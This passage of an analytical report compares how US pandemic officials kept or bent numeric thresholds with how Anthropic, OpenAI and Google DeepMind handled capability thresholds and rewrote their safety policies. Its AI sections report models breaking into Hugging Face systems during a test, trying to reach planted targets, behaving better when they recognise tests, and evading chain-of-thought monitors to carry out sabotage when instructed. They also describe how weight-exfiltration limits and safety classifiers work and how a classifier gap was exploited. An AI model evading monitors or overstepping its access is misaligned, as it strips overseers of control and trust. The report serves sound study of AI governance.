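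The city kept its triggers for individual classrooms and schools. Since September, one confirmed case had been enough to close a classroom for 14 days. Two or more cases in a week closed the whole building for 14 days if investigators could not link them to an exposure outside the school. By 7 December the city had closed 2,075 classrooms and about 240 buildings under these rules, according to Chalkbeat's *Could NYC school buildings shutter again?*. These triggers were based on infections in the school itself, and the city sent home only the people most likely to have been exposed.

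De Blasio's revision therefore looks right in hindsight, and he could reasonably have made it in October, before the average came near the limit. By closing schools first, he showed parents and teachers that he would keep an inconvenient promise. But the closure kept younger children out of in-person lessons for 18 days, and older ones for much longer.

### New York State's 9 percent limit

The city's schools still had to follow a state rule. In July 2020, Cuomo had announced that schools would have to close in any region where the seven-day average rose above 9 percent, according to NYSTIA's *NYS Coronavirus Update* (2020). He said then that it would not be "intelligent" to keep them open above that level.

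Seven of the state's ten regions passed 9 percent from late December. On 4 January 2021, Cuomo said that schools there could stay open if they ran testing programmes and found a lower infection rate than in the surrounding community, arguing that children were better off in school if it was safer than outside. Chalkbeat's *NYC school buildings can stay open* reported that New York City had again reached the limit, with a rate of 9 percent by its own count but 6.24 percent by the state's count.

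Schools would almost always meet the new condition. Chalkbeat pointed out that random tests of apparently healthy pupils and staff were unlikely to show a higher positivity rate than tests in the community. Mulgrew, who had supported closing individual schools instead of the whole system, now wanted the city's schools to close if they reached 9 percent on the state's count.

There were good reasons to drop the old rule in New York City, which had tested hundreds of thousands of people in its schools. Other districts had much less evidence. New York's association of school superintendents doubted that the state had the capacity to start testing programmes everywhere, the Associated Press (2021) reported. Cuomo could have required districts to set up testing before he exempted them from the limit. Instead, he announced the exemption after most regions had crossed the limit, and superintendents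 were still waiting for the details days later.

Cuomo had loosened the rules for businesses in a similar way. The state had used test positivity to mark small areas as yellow, orange or red zones, with the strictest measures in red. In December, when large parts of the state had passed the old red-zone levels, he said he would impose red-zone restrictions only where hospitals were running out of beds. By 7 January the state had no red zones. Cuomo said strategies had to change as the virus did, but he also wanted to limit the damage to the economy.

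### Ohio's promise to wait for 50

On 4 March 2021, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, promised to lift the state's health orders, including its mask mandate, once new cases fell to 50 per 100,000 people over two weeks. The rate had dropped from 731 in early December to 179, and he called the goal "very doable". He compared giving up then to dropping out of a marathon on purpose at mile 25. Tara Smith, an epidemiologist at Kent State University, told the Associated Press (2021) that 50 was still a moderate to high rate and that the state should keep the mask mandate even if it reached that level.

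The rate then rose, reaching 200 in mid-April. It had fallen to 123 by 12 May, when DeWine announced that the orders would end on 2 June, except in nursing homes and assisted living facilities. Rev's *Ohio Gov. Mike DeWine COVID-19 Speech Address Transcript May 12* (2021) shows that he mentioned the goal of 50 and said the state was moving towards it rapidly, but did not explain why he would no longer wait. According to Yellow Springs News' *COVID-19 update* (2021), he said at a briefing the next day that the date no longer depended on the case rate, and he did not know whether the rate would reach 50 by then.

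DeWine argued publicly that everyone aged 12 or over could now protect themselves with a vaccine, and that the three-week delay gave the unvaccinated time for a first dose. About 36 percent of Ohioans were fully vaccinated, up from 8 percent in March, so, as in California, a given case rate was probably less dangerous than before. But DeWine was already counting on vaccines when he made the promise, and he gave no estimate of what rate was now acceptable.

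He was also about to lose control of the orders. In March, Ohio's legislature had overridden his veto of a law that would, from 23 June, let it cancel health orders. On the day of his speech, House Republicans announced that they planned to cancel his. The Associated Press's *Mask Mandate And Most Other Coronavirus-Related Orders To End June 2* concluded that he had little choice. By acting first, he could at least choose the date and keep the orders for nursing homes.

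On 5 June, three days after the orders ended, the state reported a rate of 49.5, according to News 5 Cleveland's *3 days after COVID health orders dropped, Ohio reaches original case threshold*. DeWine had said that the rate was falling by two or three points a day, which would have brought it to 50 between 5 and 18 June. He could have kept his promise and probably still ended the orders before the legislature had the power to cancel them.

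The 49.5 figure is weak evidence that lifting the orders was safe, because it covers 22 May to 4 June and the orders were still in force for 11 of those 14 days. It does show that keeping the promise would have delayed lifting them only slightly. But DeWine could not be sure of that in May, because the rate had already risen once since he made the promise. A fixed date also let businesses plan, as it did in California and New Zealand.

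Ohio's figure was 123, above the threshold of 50, so the public could see that the governor had broken his promise. It was harder to tell how much the legislature had influenced him. The promise covered only one decision, lifting the orders, so after 2 June there was no rule left to return to. The usual difference between overriding a rule and revising it therefore hardly mattered.

### Colorado's move from red to orange

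Colorado assigned each county a coloured level on a "dial". Red, the second strictest level, applied above 350 new cases per 100,000 people over two weeks. That is 25 per 100,000 a day, more than three times the original limit for California's strictest tier. To move down to orange, a county also had to meet conditions on test positivity and hospital admissions.

On 30 December 2020, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado announced on Twitter that he had asked the health department to move every red county to orange on 4 January, which would let restaurants serve customers indoors at a quarter of their capacity. The Colorado Sun (2021) found that 41 of the state's 64 counties did not qualify for orange at the time of the announcement. Eight of these already had permission to loosen their restrictions, and the other 33 moved in January. Several of the counties that benefited were well above the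 limits for orange on New Year's Eve, the newspaper reported.

In a statement printed in OUT FRONT Magazine's *Denver and Front Range Move Down to Level Orange*, Polis said that the state had been in "sustained decline for 13 days" and that only 73 percent of its intensive-care beds were in use. But the announcement surprised local health officials, and CPR News' *Though Colorado Coronavirus Numbers Are Back On The Rise* (2020) reported that the state's numbers had started to rise again. A week later, Polis called hospital capacity the "north star" for deciding on restrictions, according to Westword.

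Giving hospitals priority was reasonable, and the CDC made a similar change a year later. But a statewide figure could not show whether a particular county's hospitals had room. The dial already had a hospital measure for each county, so Polis could have given it more weight and published new cut-offs. Instead he moved all the red counties at once, whether they were just over the limit or far above it.

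The state announced on 4 January that any county missing one of its metrics for more than seven days would have to consult the health department and might have to move to a stricter level. Applied as written, this rule would soon have put many of the 33 counties back under review. Residents could look up their county's case rate, but they could no longer use it to predict which rules would apply the following week.

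Enforcement had already begun to fail in at least one place. Although the state had put Garfield County in red, in mid-December the county let businesses follow the orange rules if they displayed a sign showing which level they had chosen. Of the county's three measures, only the case rate was in the red range, according to Garfield County's *County to enforce orange level COVID-19 dial standards for businesses* (2020).

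Colorado's departure has the weakest justification of all these. It may not have done much harm, but the effect of reopening dining rooms is hard to separate from that of holiday gatherings, which also affected infections at the time.

### Oregon's hospital condition

Oregon also rated its counties, with "extreme risk" as the strictest level. In early April 2021 the state revised the rule for that level. A county now had to exceed the limits for local cases and test positivity. Statewide, COVID patients also had to occupy at least 300 hospital beds, and the seven-day average of those patients had to have risen by at least 15 percent in a week. According to the Tillamook County Pioneer, the governor's office said that as more people received vaccines, cases and positivity would no longer be enough to measure the threat.

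On 20 April, 11 counties exceeded the local limits for extreme risk but stayed at a lower level because the state had not met the new hospital condition. By that Friday, the state had 283 COVID patients in hospital. Governor Kate Brown warned that several counties could move up as early as the following week, OPB (2021) reported.

On 27 April Oregon announced that 15 counties would move to extreme risk three days later. The state had 328 COVID patients in hospital, 37 percent more than a week earlier, according to *COVID-19 Update*, which Allen (2021) presented to the state senate as head of the Oregon Health Authority. The counties would stay at that level for at most three weeks, and the state set aside $20 million for businesses there. It followed the trigger but softened the response by also doubling the number of people that bars and restaurants in these counties could serve outdoors,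 from 50 to 100.

A week later, growth in the hospital average had fallen below 15 percent. All 15 counties left extreme risk on 7 May, the Tillamook County Pioneer reported. Brown's decisions matched the published conditions both when the counties entered extreme risk and when they left, but the trigger was not fully automatic. She announced each move and brought the first one forward from the state's regular review on 4 May.

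That does not prove the conditions were good. Admissions lag infections, so restrictions that began on 30 April could hardly have slowed admissions by 4 May. Growth probably slowed for other reasons, perhaps including caution after Brown's warning. The growth condition could also have ended restrictions too early. If the average had risen from 330 patients to 370 in a week, an increase of 12 percent, the counties would have left extreme risk with more people in hospital than when they entered it.

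### Comparing the cases

| Place and date | Indicator and threshold | What the rule required | What officials did | Override or revision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 18 November 2020 | Test positivity, seven-day average: 3% | Close all school buildings | Closed them at 3.00% | Neither | Keep faith with families and staff |
| New York City, 29 November 2020 | Same | Open schools only below 3% | Planned younger pupils' return at 3.9% | Revision | Schools had proved safe; more testing |
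| Colorado, 30 December 2020 | New cases per 100,000 over two weeks: 350, with two other measures | Keep counties above the limits in red | Moved all red counties to orange | Override | Falling cases; free intensive-care beds |
| New York State, 4 January 2021 | Regional test positivity, seven-day average: 9% | Close schools in the region | Let schools stay open with testing | Revision | Schools safer than their communities |
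| Oregon, 27 April 2021 | COVID patients in hospital: 300, and a 15% weekly rise | Apply extreme risk where local rates were also high | Moved 15 counties up, then back a week later | Neither | Both hospital conditions met |
| Ohio, 12 May 2021 | New cases per 100,000 over two weeks: 50 | Keep health orders until the rate fell to 50 | Set an end date at a rate of 123 | Revision | Vaccines available to everyone over 11 |

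All four departures loosened restrictions or avoided new ones. Officials sometimes departed from their usual procedure to be stricter, as with California's emergency brake, but the pressure in these cases came mostly from people who wanted schools and businesses open. The six decisions are also not a random sample, because reporters write about broken promises more often than about counties that change alert level on schedule. They therefore cannot show how often officials kept to their thresholds.

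These cases show that officials can have a good reason to change a threshold without having a good process for changing it. De Blasio's new rules used direct evidence from schools. Cuomo applied a similar argument to districts that had not collected such evidence. DeWine could point to a real fall in risk, but he did not say how large it was. Polis used a statewide trend to exempt counties in very different situations.

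In every case, the public could compare a published number with what officials did, which was not possible with New Zealand's written descriptions. But people could not judge from the numbers whether the threshold was sensible. New Yorkers knew that the city had reached 3.00 percent, but not why the limit was 3 percent instead of 5, or what the mayor's advisers thought of it.

Oregon avoided another of New York's problems by deciding beforehand how its restrictions would end. Restaurant owners in the 15 counties knew on 30 April that the strictest rules could last at most three weeks, and which hospital figures might end them sooner. When New York City closed its schools, parents knew only that they would stay closed at least through Thanksgiving.

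## What AI developers did when models neared capability thresholds

New York's mayor had a figure, to two decimal places, showing that his city had reached its limit. Anthropic had no such clear measure in May 2025, when it had to decide what to do about a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether the model would seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so it did not know whether the model had reached a threshold.

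Under its policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. On 22 May it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that standard. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in the same family, stayed under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models.

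Anthropic's rule gave it an incentive to test well, because poor tests led to more safeguards. By contrast, if a policy calls for safeguards only after tests prove a model dangerous, a developer can avoid the expense by testing badly.

### What ASL-3 added

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards were meant to withstand sophisticated non-government attackers, such as a skilled criminal group.

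The main new safeguard against misuse by users was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. If a user tricks Claude into answering, the classifiers can still block the answer.

To protect the weights, Anthropic required a second person to approve sensitive access and limited outbound network traffic. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) also describes the traffic limit. The limit works because the weights are a very large file. If they took up a terabyte and the network let out only 10 gigabytes an hour, a thief would need more than four days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

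Anthropic could release Opus 4 on the day it activated these measures because it had started work on them early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require the measures. Reviewing its old policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic concluded that ASL-3 had proved feasible overall.

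### Eleven months without classifiers on one route

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

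The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no logs to check in its normal reviews. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have kept out even the less skilled attackers the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired by one of the vendors.

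After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had harmless or harmful purposes.

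This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the platforms to plan an attack. But it depends on Claude having detected the dangerous conversations, and a careful attacker would have tried to make the questions look ordinary. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. It still changed its February 2026 rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had not considered these platforms. The company also thought it more likely that it had missed similar faults.

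In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access to the model within 90 minutes.

Anthropic had therefore made a cautious decision but carried out only part of the response. Anyone who checked its public statements during those eleven months would have concluded that it was keeping its promise. Only people with access to its systems could have discovered otherwise, and they took most of a year to do so. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was as troubled by the duration and scale of such mistakes as by the mistakes themselves. He also gave the company credit for disclosing failures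 it could have kept quiet.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was acting as though its strongest models had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one for new weapons. The second judgement depends partly on Anthropic having narrowed the higher threshold from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could replace scarce experts. The Next Web reported that the company thought its models might already give significant help.

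### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI also prepared early for its first biological threshold. By its own later account, it announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was building. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High and launched it with the required safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

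OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened its protections with each later launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. In both fields, when a model reached High, OpenAI added safeguards and went ahead with the release.

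Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to models with similar cyberattack abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. They were the first two models to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. OpenAI rated its models of that generation High and released them. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview and used it in Project Glasswing, a programme to find flaws in software.

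A threshold can make a release easier to defend. Once OpenAI had applied the safeguards for a High model, it had no reason under its framework to wait. Anthropic had no such threshold to cite and made the more restrictive choice.

### Numbers beneath the biological threshold

OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in biology. It defines Critical in words, as it does its other thresholds, but for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, staff also set numerical marks on four laboratory prediction tests. The table shows Astra's best score on each test, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of these scores came from a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

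| What the model had to predict | Mark for concern | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package their contents | 0.600 or higher | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 or higher | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 or higher | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

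Astra missed all four marks. It came closest on the first, where OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored almost exactly the same. Three of the tests use unpublished experiments, so Astra could not have memorized the answers.

These numbers are the system card's closest equivalent to California's cut-offs, but they are much less firm. OpenAI called them indicative, admitted that most were difficult to set, and expects to change them. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. None of the tests involves making a weapon, so someone must still judge what a score means. OpenAI also retired two earlier tests. In one, some versions of the model had inferred from a software variable's name that each question had a single right answer.

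OpenAI no longer learns much from test scores at the lower level. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 percent, while the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates was 36 percent. OpenAI may retire that test too, because models are close to the highest score it can usefully measure.

### Astra and the Critical level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

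According to the system card, the Preparedness Framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" at the Critical level. Before release, those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework's 2025 text also required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited network access, encryption of the weights and constant monitoring of the model during tool use. The company also introduced alignment tests that each new version had to pass before staff could use it.

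Whether this satisfied the 2025 text depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards. According to its announcement, several were still being put in place, and the company kept testing them for weeks. A strict reader could argue that all development should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and that it had written the new requirements before letting work continue. Neither side could prove its case, because the text sets no deadline and gives no outsider the power to decide. New Zealanders similarly could not show that Cabinet had broken its framework, because Cabinet had promised only to consider it.

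During an earlier cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it made its training systems more secure. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. The pause was a response to an accident and would probably have happened without any threshold.

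OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released the model two days later, four weeks after the night it first could not rule out Critical. The accident and the threshold came so close together that nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay each caused.

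### What users could and could not do

At launch, OpenAI let Astra help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but blocked it from creating exploits, or programs that take advantage of a flaw (according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). A small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities first, and vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak.

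OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on classifiers and account checks to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve.

A model might also attack something without a malicious user directing it. To test this, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. But a model may behave better than usual when it recognizes signs of a test, and OpenAI later cautioned that the absence of failures in these tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

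OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to catch problems that training misses. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught, though it had not done this on its own initiative. One of the main safeguards OpenAI added at the Critical level had therefore become less dependable in the first model that needed it.

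### How good was the evidence for the rating?

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's code engine into working attacks. OpenAI thought this score might be inflated, because the model's training data could have included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled.

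The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws during the test that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

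Results from the security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, are similar but less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39 percent success rate on the hard challenges in one set, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

This evidence clearly shows a large improvement. It is less clear that a browser, its code engine and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have chosen the lower rating but chose the higher one. The higher rating is more believable than a convenient finding would have been because it took up company time and required OpenAI to restrict its product.

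Independent evidence came in December from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Specialists had reviewed the network's design for weaknesses, according to the institute's paper on the test. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

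Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168.

The test is mainly relevant to the second route to Critical, which is a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result also supports OpenAI's boundary between High and Critical, because the model rated High failed and the two rated Critical succeeded.

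However, the conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Because the institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, its test is good evidence of what the models can do but doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using them. How well the safeguards work mattered more to the decision to release Astra, and the public still relies mostly on OpenAI's own tests to judge that.

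### Google DeepMind's early warnings

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold, an early warning, for the company's first critical level of cyber ability, but not the level itself. It released the model and planned to test for cyber ability more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Later that year it reported an early warning for chemical and biological weapons in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, and released that too. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

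An alert of this kind gives a developer time to prepare, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before their first biological thresholds. But when several models in a row set off the same alert, outsiders can't tell how much closer each one has come to the critical level. Austin's residents could follow changes between alerts on a daily chart of hospital admissions. A developer could provide something similar by publishing, with each alert, what further result would persuade it that a model had reached the critical level.

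### Safeguards or delay

The table lists the first time Anthropic or OpenAI treated each biological or cyber threshold as crossed or possibly crossed. It leaves out later models at the same level, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. It also leaves out Google DeepMind's alerts, which come before the level at which the company requires safeguards.

| Developer and threshold | Date | What the developer concluded | Response | Time until release |
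|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | May 2025 | Could not rule it out | Released with ASL-3 safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, High in biology | July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution | Released with safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | Treated as High | Released with safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | August 2026 | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it | Paused some work and delayed release, then released with safeguards and limited access | Four weeks |

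In three of the four cases, as far as outsiders can tell, the developer added safeguards and released the model on schedule. In the fourth, it added safeguards and delayed the release. No developer in the table permanently withheld a model because of a biological or cyber threshold.

Four cases at two companies are too few to give a reliable rate. In at least three of them, the company acted before it had proof that its model had crossed a threshold, whereas in the four American departures during the pandemic, officials loosened restrictions or avoided new ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the companies' measures affected fewer people. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens inconveniences a few biologists, while closing New York's schools affected 300,000 children who had been attending in person.

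Developers have also held back models when no threshold required it. Anthropic delayed Mythos Preview, and it uses a stronger model, called Model 2, internally and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Thezvi suggested several possible reasons, including that Model 2 is specialized for internal work or too dangerous to sell. Because Anthropic hasn't given a reason, the decision can't count as an example of a threshold working. A model kept in-house can also still be stolen, and Anthropic still protects its weights only to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover attacks by governments.

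Thezvi thought that both companies had so far made good decisions about what to release, but he expected them to follow their own sense of the danger rather than the written policy. If a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. The developer would also treat a model that seemed dangerous as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. Mythos Preview fits this second prediction. Thezvi wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they thought a particular crossing should not count, because people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons to discount one. De Blasio had made nearly the same argument for closing New York's schools.

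The burdens of these measures are known only in outline. Anthropic called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra, but the company gave no figure. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity and the work of people defending their own networks. OpenAI could not sell its best model for four weeks, and it postponed training runs, which may have delayed later models too.

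Developers sacrificed too little in these cases to show what they would do if keeping a commitment meant giving up a product. Anthropic and OpenAI had most of their biological safeguards ready before they needed them, and OpenAI completed its cyber safeguards for Astra within a month. The harder case is a model that reaches a threshold when its developer has no adequate safeguard and no prospect of one soon, while a rival is about to release something similar.

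## How AI developers have rewritten their thresholds and pause commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop in that situation. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew this promise in version 3.0, the largest of the policy's eight revisions since September 2023. The latest, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In some of the smaller revisions, Anthropic changed a requirement just before a model would have had to meet it.

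### Changes before 2026

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to leave a sixfold margin in scale between the models it tested and the next threshold, and to spend 1 percent of computing power on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

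In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the margin should be. That is a fair objection to the number six, but without a fixed margin, outsiders could no longer show that the company had fallen short of one.

Version 2.0 also weakened a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Under version 1.0, a model that reached this threshold needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, it only needed more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the ability was not dangerous enough at that level to require them.

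Version 2.0 was stricter in another respect, because Anthropic could no longer rely on a fixed list of tests and had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Because of this rule, Anthropic applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it was developing models at the level below. Under the old rule, it would have had to define its ASL-4 tests before Opus 4 came out seven weeks later. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

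On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This may well be right, but the reasoning did not depend on anything new about Opus 4. Anthropic could have published it months earlier, when there would have been less reason to suspect the company of adjusting the standard to fit its defences.

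### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons for it. First, its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the American government had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, though Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by the time the hardest safeguards were due. Third, one company might be unable to build those safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

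Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The argument is strongest for a long pause. A developer that pauses for six weeks loses revenue but probably keeps its place among the leaders, so fear of falling behind does not explain why Anthropic stopped promising even short pauses.

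Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The gap is widest for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI protect their models against hackers backed by the most powerful states, and even against a malicious chief executive. Its own plans include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks of how Claude behaves. These are useful, but Anthropic could do all of this and still fall well short of what it thinks would make such a model safe.

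The new Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The goals are not binding, although the company says it will try not to weaken one just because it could not reach it. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported meeting this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is a good start, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

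Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers the company's public models and the riskiest models it uses internally, estimates the overall danger, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report too.

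Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because they revealed so much, including the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 people, so fewer employees can now check the full text. However, it must now tell the public whenever it has redacted something.

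### The case against the rewrite

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first. They thought a pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company carried on. They also worried that other developers would weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

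Many people had understood Anthropic's old promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, although a footnote had always allowed it to relax its safeguards under some conditions. According to GovAI, the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

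Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably after studying it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and later used the footnote, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last because they had never thought a pause likely and would rather have an honest policy than a promise nobody intends to keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause.

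Their three options leave out a smaller promise that Anthropic could have kept. It could have committed to stop for a fixed time, such as 60 days, whenever it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and to let the board decide what to do next. This would have given the public the same warning without requiring the company to stop competing. GovAI suggested other commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with little downside, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

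### What happens if a rival is less careful

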